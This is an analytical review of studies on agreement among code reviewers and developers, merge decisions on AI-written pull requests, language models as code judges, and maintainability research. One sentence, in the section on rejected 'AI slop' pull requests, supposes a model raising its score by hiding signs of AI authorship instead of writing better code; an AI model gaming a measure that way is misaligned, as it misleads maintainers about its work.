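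In *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, Thongtanunam and Hassan looked for signs that visible information, such as earlier votes, influenced reviewers of 83,750 OpenStack and Qt patches. Reviewers were more likely to vote for a patch if they had often reviewed its author's work before, if a larger share of the earlier votes were positive, and if earlier reviewers had left fewer comments. These factors were more strongly associated with the vote than the patch characteristics in the analysis, such as the number of added lines.

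The association doesn't prove that reviewers copy each other. A good patch would get favorable votes even if reviewers couldn't see each other's scores, and the number of added lines is a weak guide to a patch's quality. But copying does happen. Thongtanunam and Hassan quote one reviewer who gave a +2 because an earlier reviewer had given a +1. They also found only a weak association between these voting habits and later defects in the patches. So the habits may do little harm to the software but still make the votes a poor measure of agreement.

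Influence can also keep people from voting. Under a practice called lazy consensus, reviewers stay out of a discussion once someone else has raised a concern. A second reviewer who privately likes the patch then leaves no vote, and the records contain no conflict. Consistent with this, the positive vote came first in most recorded conflicts. Hirao and colleagues report a figure of 70%, but their counts of the voting patterns add up to about 80%.

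Patches don't reach reviewers at random either. In these communities, a tool may assign reviewers by expertise, the author may invite them, or they may volunteer. Reviewers also play different roles. Of the 20 most active reviewers that Hirao and colleagues examined, 16 were more likely to interrupt a run of positive votes than a run of negative ones. The other four held senior managerial roles and seemed to join late to push high-priority patches through. Local habits can also affect votes. Ihar Hrachyshka, an OpenStack contributor, complained that reviewers competed over how many −1 votes they could give for tiny mistakes, and reminded them in 2017 that a +1 on the first version doesn't make anyone a bad reviewer.

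Experiments can control what reviewers see. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes one in which reviewers started with an existing comment that pointed out a bug. The comment did not make them overlook other kinds of bugs, although the experimenters had expected it to. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) puts the number of participants in that experiment at 85 and reports another in which 29 professionals carried out 72 reviews, some starting from a machine-written review. Both experiments counted the bugs that people found. To measure agreement on merging, researchers would have to give several maintainers the same patch and ask each whether to accept it, without showing them the others' votes.

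### Asking maintainers to review merged patches again

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) comes closer to such a test. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to open-source projects. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if the patch passes a set of tests.

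AI agents wrote 296 of the patches. The other 47 were human-written patches, chosen at random from those the projects had merged for the same 95 issues. METR put all the patches into private copies of the projects, restored to their historical state, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each one. For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress toward being mergeable, from 0% to 100%.

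The reviewers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), but they rated 40 of the 47 (about 85%) as at least 80% of the way to mergeable. So they considered at least 8 of the 15 patches they sent back nearly ready. METR takes this as a sign that subjective judgment plays a part in the last steps before a merge. A vote to "accept" or "request changes" hides how close these cases were, much as a yes-or-no question about readability does.

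The 68% figure is based on 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 54% to 80%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for noise in the maintainers' decisions. A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%, but it would get 63% if the true figure were 54%, and 43% if it were 80%. METR's published confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

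The 68% also doesn't measure how often two maintainers agree. The original merge often followed discussion and revision, with automated checks running. In METR's study, maintainers judged patches for old issues without those checks. They did know that the patches had passed a set of tests, and they were told not to require new ones. Their projects' standards may have risen since the original merge. But maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which could have made them more lenient.

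No two maintainers reviewed the same patch. Only scikit-learn had two maintainers in the study, and METR divided its patches between them at random. The 68% acceptance rate is therefore consistent with very different levels of agreement. If standards have risen and all of today's maintainers share the new ones, two of them would send back the same 32% of patches and agree every time. If each sent back 32% at random, they would agree on about 56% of patches (0.68² + 0.32²), and kappa would be 0. The sample also included no human patches that the projects had rejected, so a maintainer who accepted everything would have scored 100%. Having both scikit-learn maintainers review the same mixture of merged and rejected patches would give an agreement coefficient.

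The AI patches did worse than the human ones. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate, and they would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some patches for code quality, such as wordy code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke other code or failed to solve the problem despite passing the tests, so code quality explains only part of the gap.

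The five models in the study came out between mid-2024 and September 2025. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human authors can usually revise their patches. The results are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

### What merges and closures of AI-written changes record

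Other studies from 2026 use projects' decisions about AI-written pull requests. According to *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the refactoring changes that AI agents proposed. Many of the merged changes added warnings from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for style problems and likely errors, though they often removed other warnings too. Some added warnings from a security checker, with no visible discussion. A maintainer may have good reason to ignore a style warning, but if nobody mentions it, the records don't show whether the maintainer chose to ignore it or missed it.

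*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested whether changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster did so. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the change had helped. A merge may be better evidence of readability than of speed, because reviewers can see names and structure by reading a patch but can't see how fast the code runs.

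Rejections of AI-written code are even harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as unwanted AI output. Maintainers closed most of them without comment or review. The reasons they did give included incorrect fixes and changes of unreasonable size, but also duplicated work and violations of the project's AI policy. Some maintainers objected to AI-written code on principle, and some said only that the change looked AI-generated. A model trained on these closures could improve its score by hiding the signs of AI authorship without writing better code.

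### Review comments as training data

Reviewers can use written comments to explain what is wrong with a change and how to fix it, which votes don't show. Researchers have trained code review models on comments paired with the lines they concern, but many comments in these datasets are unsuitable for training.

In *Too Noisy To Learn*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) examined a random sample of 270 review comments from CodeReviewer, a widely used dataset with 117,739 training examples. They called a comment valid if it clearly asked for an improvement to the code, and noisy if it was vague or requested no change. For example, they counted "Why do we have this flag?" as noisy and a suggestion for a simpler way to create a list as valid. They judged 98 of the 270 comments (36%) to be noisy, even though CodeReviewer's creators had already filtered the dataset.

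The two annotators did not fully agree on which of the first 50 comments were noisy (Cohen's kappa was 0.57). After they discussed their differences, kappa rose to 0.83, and one of them labeled the other 220 comments, consulting colleagues on unclear cases. The 36% figure therefore depends partly on the standard they settled on.

Liu and colleagues then used two language models, both now very old, to filter the whole training set. GPT-3.5 kept only 39,625 examples. In the labeled sample, 85% of the comments it kept were valid, but it discarded 63% of the valid comments. Llama 3 kept 87,872 examples, and 75% of the comments it kept in the sample were valid.

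A model trained on the examples GPT-3.5 selected did better than one trained on everything, despite having a third as much data. Liu and colleagues compared the models using BLEU, which measures how closely a model's comments match the wording of human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on the selection raised the score from 5.73 to 6.04 overall, and from 6.17 to 6.97 on valid comments. A model trained on a random selection of the same size scored 5.63 overall, so the gain came from the choice of examples. All these scores are low, partly because reviewers can phrase the same request in many ways.

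Human ratings improved more clearly. The average informativeness rating for the comments rose from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5, and relevance rose from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3. But the filter favored explicit suggestions, and comments with them also scored higher on the informativeness scale, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the suggestions were correct, so their results show that filtering makes a model's comments more specific, but not that it improves the model's judgment.

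Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, drew a new sample of 383 examples from the same dataset and found 184 of them, or 48%, unsuitable. Of these, 98 did not ask for a change and 25 were unclear. The other 61 depended on something outside the lines shown, such as code elsewhere in the file or an earlier comment. If those 61 were counted as suitable, the unsuitable share would be 32%, close to the figure from Liu and colleagues. Much of the difference between the two studies therefore seems to come from how they treated missing context.

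A review comment may be excellent advice even when it relies on context that the training example leaves out, but without that context the model can only learn to guess. Deleting such comments removes some of the maintainers' knowledge of the whole project, which is part of what makes their judgments valuable. Adding the missing code to the example would keep that knowledge but would make the dataset larger and more complicated.

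Centellas-Claros and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini their list of problems to look for, but this barely improved the filtering. Newer models might do much better. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, a 2026 study, uses a language model to curate review comments by criteria such as clarity, conciseness and civility. But a clear and polite comment may express only one reviewer's taste. The annotators in these studies judged whether a comment was usable, not whether another maintainer of the same project would have asked for the same change.

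## Seventy-three developers choose between two working solutions

Merge records rarely show what several developers independently think of the same code. Mokhova and colleagues (May 2026) collected independent judgments on 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem in different ways, like the two email functions. Three developers rated each pair.

### The pairs and the raters

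Each pair was meant to differ in one of four properties: commenting, modularity (how far the code is split into small functions and classes), computational complexity (how much time and memory the program needs) and readability. Mokhova and colleagues first surveyed 25 software engineers about how they handle each property in their own work and whether that depends more on habit or on the project.

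To make a pair, the researchers gave CodeGemma-7B, a small model from 2024, an existing solution and told it that the solution scored very low on one property. They asked for a version that would score high, checked the result by hand, then ran the code and compared the outputs. About 14% of the snippets produced mismatches, which the researchers attributed to random test values and small formatting differences, so they kept every pair.

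For readability, the researchers selected pairs using an automatic score based on surface features such as line length and the number of comments. Most of the older readability scores barely correlated with programmers' opinions in the survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues, so some of these pairs may have looked about equally readable to a person.

The 73 raters were paid crowdworkers who had passed an entry test with eight pairs of programs. The test checked whether they could see the difference between two versions and did not assess their taste. This was sensible, because a test of taste would have admitted mainly people who shared the researchers' own. However, passing the entry test showed only that the raters could read code, so it did not establish that they were experts.

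Raters saw a definition of the property being tested and the question "Which of these two codes would you most likely choose in your daily work?" They answered on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), which has no neutral option, so a rater with no preference had to choose 2 or 3. In a pilot, people rated about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds. A rater can notice in 40 seconds that one version has more comments, but can't work out how two algorithms will perform on large inputs.

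### How far apart two developers were

On average, two developers who rated the same pair were 1.93 points apart on commenting, 1.81 on modularity, 1.67 on complexity and 1.49 on readability. The overall average was 1.74.

Mokhova and colleagues don't compare these figures with chance, but a baseline is easy to calculate. If two people independently choose among six answers uniformly at random, their answers will be about 1.94 points apart on average. The developers' ratings for commenting were almost exactly that far apart.

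With three raters, the distance between the highest and lowest ratings is always 1.5 times the average gap between two raters. For commenting, this distance therefore averaged about 2.9 points. A distance of three points or more means that one developer preferred version A and another preferred version B, so one developer's vote on such a pair does little to predict another's. For the average to reach 2.9, developers must have split this way on at least 30% of the commenting pairs, and the true share is probably higher.

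A fairer baseline would use the answers people actually gave, as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do. If most raters chose 2 or 3, two unrelated answers would usually be close together, so a gap of 1.74 would be worse than chance. The same gap would show considerable agreement if most chose 0 or 5, because unrelated answers would often be far apart. Anyone can calculate the exact baseline from the dataset the researchers have released.

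### Measuring agreement without a right answer

Mokhova and colleagues deliberately report no agreement coefficient. They argue that the ratings are subjective, and that it would be paradoxical to aim for a gold standard, meaning one correct answer for each pair. They are right that nobody can be wrong about which program they would rather use, but an agreement coefficient can be calculated without a correct answer.

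Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *AltRA-Test*. They note that researchers use agreement coefficients because there is no ground truth to check the labels against. Even modest agreement shows that the raters share something if it is clearly above chance.

The gap that Mokhova and colleagues report is already half of such a coefficient. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, and as *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) notes, researchers can choose how to measure the difference between two ratings. With the plain distance in points, the observed disagreement is 1.74, and only the expected disagreement is missing. This table shows what the coefficient would be under three assumptions about how people used the scale:

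| Property | Answers spread evenly | Fewer extreme answers | More extreme answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 0.01 | −0.14 | 0.13 |
| Modularity | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Complexity | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Overall | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.21 |

These figures are calculations, not published results. The second column assumes that 10% of the answers fall at each end of the scale and 20% on each point between, which gives an expected gap of 1.70. The third assumes 25% at each end, 15% on each point next to the ends and 10% on each middle point, which gives 2.21.

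Agreement is low under all three assumptions, and lowest for commenting. It appears highest for readability, but that ranking is uncertain because each property needs its own baseline. If the versions in the readability pairs looked much alike, raters would have chosen 2 or 3 more often, and the gap between their ratings would be small even without real agreement.

Overall agreement is probably above zero, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the AI models that rated the same pairs, had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the developers' ratings, which would be impossible if those ratings were pure individual noise. If 0.45 is the correlation with the average of the three developers' ratings, that average has a reliability of at least 0.45², or about 0.20. That would imply a reliability of at least about 0.08 for a single developer's ratings, using the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse.

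Low agreement is common when people compare the outputs of AI models. Omar and colleagues calculate an alpha of 0.28 for MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. They calculate less than 0.2 for most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs such as images and speech. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports 0.25 for another set of preferences. Developers choosing between two working programs may agree no better than people choosing between two chatbot answers.

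Psychologists of art have measured how much of a preference is shared and how much is personal. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Liking a picture that everyone likes is shared taste, while liking it more than others do is private taste if the difference persists a week later. Changes in a person's rating between the sessions are mostly noise. Private taste made up about 75% of all taste for the artworks and 40% for the faces.

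Two people's ratings of the artworks correlated at only about 0.2 on average, but the same person's ratings a week apart correlated at about 0.7. So the low agreement came mainly from stable differences in taste rather than carelessness. Mokhova and colleagues report no repeat ratings, so low agreement about comments could mean that developers have firm but different tastes, or that they don't care much and clicked almost at random. Vitale and colleagues found no explanation for up to a third of the pairs of readability ratings they examined, so much of the low agreement about comments could be noise.

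### Models that contradict their own stated preferences

Mokhova and colleagues also tested 13 language models, all from 2025 or earlier. They asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as "more computationally complex code" and "less computationally complex code", and then between two programs that fit those descriptions. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistent the two choices are. A second score measures how consistently a model picks the same option when the two swap places.

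| Model | Consistent between description and code | Consistent after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Qwen3-8B looks very consistent, but the two scores have to be read together, because a model that always picks the same letter would get a perfect first score and a zero on the second. Worked examples raised the first score for some models but made little difference to the second.

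GPT-5's score of 0.25 is odd for a different reason. If the score is simply the share of matching choices, choosing at random would give 0.5, so GPT-5 must have systematically chosen code that didn't fit the description it preferred. These choices can still be consistent, because a description of one property leaves out everything else that a reader sees in the code. "More computationally complex" sounds bad on its own, but the slower program is often shorter and simpler to read. In four of the five complexity pairs that the researchers print, GPT-5 strongly preferred the version labeled more complex, usually because it was simple.

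The order of the options also affects models that predict real developers' choices. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 models on choices that developers had made while using AI coding tools. They report accuracy on all the pairs and on only those where a model made the same choice after the options were swapped. The ratio of the two implies that swapping changed GPT-5's choice on about 14% of code completions, 17% of chat answers and 24% of code edits. For a fine-tuned judge based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, swapping changed the choice on about 70% of the chat answers.

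Mittal and colleagues also had people judge 30 examples of each kind. The majority of these judges agreed with the original developer's choice in 83% of the completions, 70% of the chat answers and 67% of the edits. With only 30 examples, the 95% confidence interval for the edits runs from about 49% to 81%, which just includes the 50% expected by chance.

### The right spread of answers on the wrong items

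Mokhova and colleagues then had five models rate the pairs on the developers' six-point scale. Most of the models chose the ends of the scale far more often than the developers did. The exception was GPT-5 (called GPT-5-mini in an appendix), whose overall mix of ratings was close to the developers' for every property except commenting.

The researchers measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions. GPT-5 scored 0.12 overall and 0.04 for readability. But this measure ignores which answer belongs to which pair, so randomly shuffling the developers' ratings across pairs would still give a divergence of 0. On individual pairs, GPT-5's ratings were often far from the developers', with an average gap of 1.85.

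This 1.85 is not directly comparable with the developers' own 1.74, and Claude's 1.49 and Qwen3-Coder-30B's 1.25 don't show that those models understand developers better than other developers do. The researchers measured a model's distance from the average of the three human ratings, but a developer's distance from another individual developer. It is easier to get close to the average. Suppose three developers answer 1, 1 and 4. They are 2 points apart on average, but a model that answers 2 has a gap of 0, although none of them gave that answer.

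The advantage is large even when the raters don't agree at all. If three people rate at random, their ratings are 1.94 points apart on average. A model could appear to beat them without reading any code. It would be about 1.65 points from their average if it also rated at random, and only 0.89 points from it if it always answered 3.

Something like this seems to have happened with readability. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the smallest readability gap of any model, at 1.02, but the correlation between its ratings and the developers' was only 0.02. Claude had a gap of 1.29 and a correlation of 0.32. Claude was therefore better at telling which version developers would prefer, despite its larger gap.

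GPT-5's result is more informative because it did badly on the easier test. A model's distance from an average can't be larger than its average distance from the individuals, so GPT-5 was on average at least 1.85 points from individual developers, who were on average 1.74 points from each other. Most of the difference comes from commenting, where GPT-5's gap was 2.31. Given the spread of the developers' ratings, a model choosing uniformly at random among the six answers would have had a gap of at most about 2.0. GPT-5's ratings may have strongly favored a commenting style that many of the developers did not prefer, or it may have used the ends of the scale too much.

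A fair comparison measures the model and a human against the same standard. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one human rater at a time and check whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining raters. Omar and colleagues replace one of three human ratings with the model's and check whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. Their test suits these data because it doesn't require the same people to rate every item.

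The test requires an agreement coefficient, however. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random started to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The developers' overall agreement could well be below 0.2. Without the coefficient, nobody can tell whether a model passed because it had learned the developers' shared taste or because they shared too little taste to learn.

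### Why the developers disagreed

Some developers also explained their choices in writing, covering about six pairs an hour. Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 complexity pairs on which at least one developer disagreed with GPT-5, and they published five of them. The sample is too small and selective to show how common each cause of disagreement is, but the developers' reasons show that a single number can combine several kinds of disagreement.

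One pair of solutions found the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The shorter version uses repeated subtraction, while the longer one uses division and also calculates some extra values. One developer slightly preferred the longer version because the shorter one would call itself too many times on a large input. GPT-5 strongly preferred the shorter one. Its explanation was that the shorter version was fine for small and medium numbers, though the longer one would be better for very large ones. The developer and GPT-5 agreed about the code but assumed different inputs. By default, Python stops a function that calls itself more than about 1,000 times, so the subtraction version could fail on an input such as 5,000 and 1. Whether both solutions "work" therefore also depends on the size of the numbers. A line stating the expected size might have settled the matter.

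In a second pair, also about common divisors, a developer and GPT-5 both preferred the plain version to one that calculated unneeded values, and for much the same reason. The measure still recorded a gap between them because the developer gave a mild rating of 2 and GPT-5 gave a 0.

In a third, the raters noticed the same things but weighed them differently. The task was to find the longest sequence of characters that two strings share in the same order. One version was very slow on long strings but had clear comments, and the other was fast but poorly commented. One developer leaned toward the slow version, arguing that any working algorithm is acceptable if it has proper comments. Another leaned toward the fast one but complained about its comments. More information about the inputs might have changed the first developer's mind, but this looks more like a difference in taste. Because the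 versions also differed in their comments, a rating collected under "complexity" was partly a rating of comments.

A fourth pair may not belong in a study of taste. The task was to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit and return both the total value and the chosen items. A developer slightly preferred the faster version. GPT-5 strongly preferred the slower one, with the explanation that the faster one returned only the value. If that is correct, the faster program did not do what the task asked, and a rater who missed this wrongly assumed that both programs worked.

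In the last example, GPT-5 strongly preferred bubble sort to merge sort. Bubble sort is simple but becomes very slow on long lists, where merge sort is normally much faster. Mokhova and colleagues cite this preference as an example of brittle reasoning that ignores well-known facts about algorithms. But two of the three developers also preferred bubble sort, with ratings of 1, and the third leaned only slightly toward merge sort. GPT-5 also correctly noted that this merge sort removed items from the front of a list, which is slow in Python because the remaining items have to move up. Timing the two programs would show whether this merge sort is slower than bubble sort on lists of a realistic length.

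## Do the ratings predict how hard code is to maintain?

When developers agree on which of two designs is easier to maintain, the only way to find out whether they are right is to have people maintain both, which can take weeks. Speed is easier to check, because timing two sorting programs shows which is faster.

### Four companies build the same system

Simula Research Laboratory in Norway needed a web system to keep track of its research studies. It hired four consultancies to build one each, independently, from the same specification. The systems, called A to D, did the same job but differed widely in size and design. Their prices ranged from about €18,000 for C to €61,000 for D.

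Two very experienced Java consultants assessed the code before anyone had to maintain it. In *Assessment of Software System Evolvability* (2007), Anda reports that they chose their own criteria without communicating with each other, yet their criteria and conclusions were very similar. Anda lists 11 characteristics they considered important, including a sensible choice of classes, a three-layer architecture, good names and simplicity.

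After about two years, Simula had to adapt all four systems because of a new website platform. Simula hired six developers from companies in the Czech Republic and Poland, choosing them from 65 candidates partly based on a programming test. Each developer connected one system to a new data source, replaced its login and added a customizable report, then repeated these tasks on a second system.

Yamashita and Counsell (2012), in *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability*, compared the results with the experts' predictions. They used only each developer's first system, because the second took about half as long. Where two developers worked on a system, the table gives their average:

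| System | Lines of code | Criteria met (of 11) | Rank, expert 1 | Rank, expert 2 | Hours of maintenance | Defects introduced (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,937 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 84 | 15 |
| B | 14,549 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 131 | 21 |
| C | 7,208 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 59 | 9.5 |
| D | 8,293 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 63 | 10 |

The two experts ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.8, calculated from the table. But the correlations between their rankings and the hours of maintenance were only 0.2 and −0.4. Both ranked System A first, but it came third in maintenance time. System C, which met one of the 11 criteria, took the least time and had the fewest new defects.

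These results come from very few people. System A's two developers needed 57 and 110 hours, so if Simula had hired only the faster one, A would have come first. B and D had one developer each. *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, by Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, measured the time developers spent on the systems' files in both rounds and adjusted for practice. C again needed the least work and B the most, but A and D swapped places. Both analyses therefore support the experts' low opinion of B but not of C.

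The experts' written remarks were more accurate than their rankings. The experts noted that small changes to C might be easy, but that nobody could realistically extend it very far. Simula's three tasks were small or medium-sized. The experts also thought D might be a better choice than A if the system had to grow a lot. The rankings omitted these conditions, as preference pairs would.

Yamashita and Counsell also sorted the systems into groups of high, medium and low maintainability. They report a kappa of 0.50 between the experts and the outcomes, and 0.75 between a simple count of code smells and the outcomes. But these figures are the raw shares of systems placed in the right group (two and three out of four). Corrected for chance, kappa is 0.20 for the experts and 0.64 for the smell count. The 0.20 also assumes that the experts ranked system B last, but only one of them did. Anda's summary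 puts system C last, which would lower the experts' kappa to −0.20.

The smell count did well largely because it follows size. B, by far the largest system, had 161 smells, and C, the smallest, had 44. Ordering the systems by lines of code alone gives a correlation of 0.8 with the hours. But four systems have only 24 possible orderings, so a good match can easily be luck.

### What remains of code smells after allowing for size

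Sjøberg and colleagues studied individual files, which gave them far more data. A plug-in recorded how long each developer spent on each file, and two commercial tools searched the files for 12 kinds of code smell. The study tests the smell definitions rather than anyone's ratings, but those definitions came from experienced developers' views of bad design.

Files with smells were on average twice as long as files without any, so the researchers had to separate the effect of smells from that of length. They used regression, which estimates how effort changes with one factor while the others stay the same. All their models allowed for differences between developers, systems and rounds:

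| Factors added to the model | Variation in effort explained |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 12 code smells | 36% |
| File size | 38% |
| 12 code smells and file size | 42% |
| File size and number of changes | 58% |
| 12 code smells, file size and number of changes | 58% |

File size alone explained slightly more than all 12 smells together. Once the model included both size and the number of changes to the file, the smells added nothing. None was significantly associated with more work, and one, a class that doesn't use much of what it inherits, was associated with less work.

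Adjusting for the number of changes may hide some of the harm, however. Sjøberg and colleagues treat that number as a sign of how well the developer worked, but a bad design can also force a developer to change a file repeatedly. Comparing only files with equally many changes would then remove part of the design's effect. The model that adjusts for size but not changes avoids this problem. In that model, feature envy was still associated with more effort (p = 0.041), but with 12 smells tested, one such result could easily be chance.

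Measuring time per file also misses the extra work a file causes elsewhere. A method with feature envy may complicate work on the class whose data it uses, and splitting a large class moves work into other files. Systems C and D contained about the same amount of code, but C's files were on average twice as long. Work on C's files took about 17 hours, compared with 28 for D's, after adjusting for practice. The professionals who rated Java classes for Schnappinger and colleagues disliked long files and might well have preferred D's. Two systems are too few to show that longer files are better, but splitting files doesn't guarantee less work.

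Other studies provide somewhat more evidence that smells predict maintenance problems. Sjøberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which 24 students and professionals answered questions about code. Those working with code that had both a god class and an oversized method needed more effort and gave fewer correct answers, while either smell alone made no difference. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, found that smells in the design of classes were linked to faults more consistently than smells in single methods. But the review found inconsistent results for directly measured maintenance effort.

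### Finding code readable and understanding it

Readability ratings could still be useful if readable code is easier to understand. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested whether automatic measurements can predict understanding. They showed 63 developers up to eight pieces of Java code each and collected 444 evaluations in total. For each piece, the developers said whether they understood it and, if they said yes, answered three questions about it. The researchers also recorded how long the developers took.

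They compared the results with 121 measurements, including the readability scores of Buse and Weimer, Posnett, and Dorn, or the features those scores are based on. None correlated significantly with whether developers thought they understood the code or with how well they actually understood it. Models that combined measurements did better, but not well enough for practical use.

Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of code that looks readable but is hard to understand. Four short lines fetch a browser cookie and add it to a web request. The names are clear and the layout is tidy, so both a developer and the readability models would call the code readable. But a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might return nothing, cause an error or change something else, and someone rating readability at a glance may not consider these possibilities.

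This experiment tested formulas, but human ratings could predict understanding better. Suppose a formula correlates with people's ratings at 0.7, about the best that Dorn achieved, and the ratings correlate with understanding at 0.3. If the formula is related to understanding only through the ratings, it would correlate with understanding at just 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3), which is easy to miss in a study. To test the ratings directly, researchers could ask one group of developers which version of some code they prefer, then time another group answering questions about each version.

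Which version of a program is easier to maintain may also depend on the developer's experience. Sjøberg and colleagues cite an experiment with consultants that compared a centralized design, in which a few classes make most of the decisions, with a delegated design, in which many classes share them. The usual advice against god classes favors delegation. Senior consultants did better with the delegated design, but junior and intermediate consultants did better with the centralized one. A panel of senior developers could therefore agree on the design that suits them best, even though it is harder for junior colleagues to work with.

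### Perceived quality and productivity at Google

The strongest evidence for developers' judgments comes from people rating the code they work on every day. Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022) repeatedly surveyed developers at Google to find out what affects their productivity.

A single survey could not rule out that developers who consider their code good also feel productive because they are more experienced or tend to give everything high marks. Repeated surveys let researchers compare each developer's answers over time. Experience changes slowly and a habit of giving high marks hardly changes at all, so neither can easily explain why someone's ratings rise from one survey to the next.

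Cheng and colleagues also used the order of events to separate cause from effect. If better code makes developers more productive, productivity should tend to rise after a developer's opinion of the code improves from one survey to the next. If productive developers simply have more time to clean up their code, productivity should rise first. Cheng and colleagues found that higher perceived quality tended to precede higher perceived productivity, but not the reverse.

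This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a simple correlation, but weaker than an experiment. A quieter period at work might let a team tidy its code first and feel more productive a few months later, even if the tidying didn't help. Both measures are the developer's own opinion, so the study doesn't show that anyone finished work faster. The developers also knew the code they rated, so their judgments may be much better than those of a rater who spends 40 seconds on two unfamiliar programs.

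### AI agents that inherit code

AI agents now maintain code too, and researchers can give an agent the same task on two versions of the code without either attempt affecting the other. Hiring Simula's six developers, by contrast, cost about €50,000.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a method called CodeThread for such comparisons. They took existing benchmark tasks, removed the contents of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests and did not already solve the benchmark task. An agent then attempted the task twice, once starting from the agent-written functions and once from the original human ones.

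They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. All four models are well behind the best models of December 2026. In 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. Across the 406 tasks on which all four models could be compared, the average drop works out at about 5.5 points.

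To explain the gap, Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points. They measured the inherited code with four common maintainability metrics, two for complexity and two for size. None helped predict which starting point would succeed. The estimated effects were close to zero but too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code handles bad input or errors. When it had, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. The email function from earlier can illustrate such a change:

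```python
email = user.email                     # stops with an error if the field is missing
email = getattr(user, "email", None)   # continues without an address
```

The existing tests might not include a user record without an email field, in which case both lines would pass. If the next task is to report damaged records, the second line hides the error that the agent needs to detect. A human reviewer could easily miss this, or even prefer the second line because it looks more careful.

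This explains only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues used a language model to trace the failures and linked only about a fifth of them directly to such a change. All the predictors together explained little of the difference.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for harm to later maintenance in behavior that was already broken. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once on code containing the developers' earlier changes and once on code containing the agents' own. Five coding systems, each running on two newer models, produced 1,996 comparisons.

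Working from their own earlier changes lowered the agents' success on the new task by 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). When success also required all the tests from earlier changes to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. But in 68% of the comparisons, the agent's own code already failed some of those earlier tests before the new task began:

| Agent's own code at the start | Comparisons | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
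|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Success means passing the new tests and all earlier tests. The agents could not see the earlier tests and were not asked to fix old failures, so the 1.9% is partly a result of how success is defined. But the broken code also made new work harder. When agents inherited their own failing code, the share of new tasks they solved was 7.6 percentage points lower, even when only the new tests counted.

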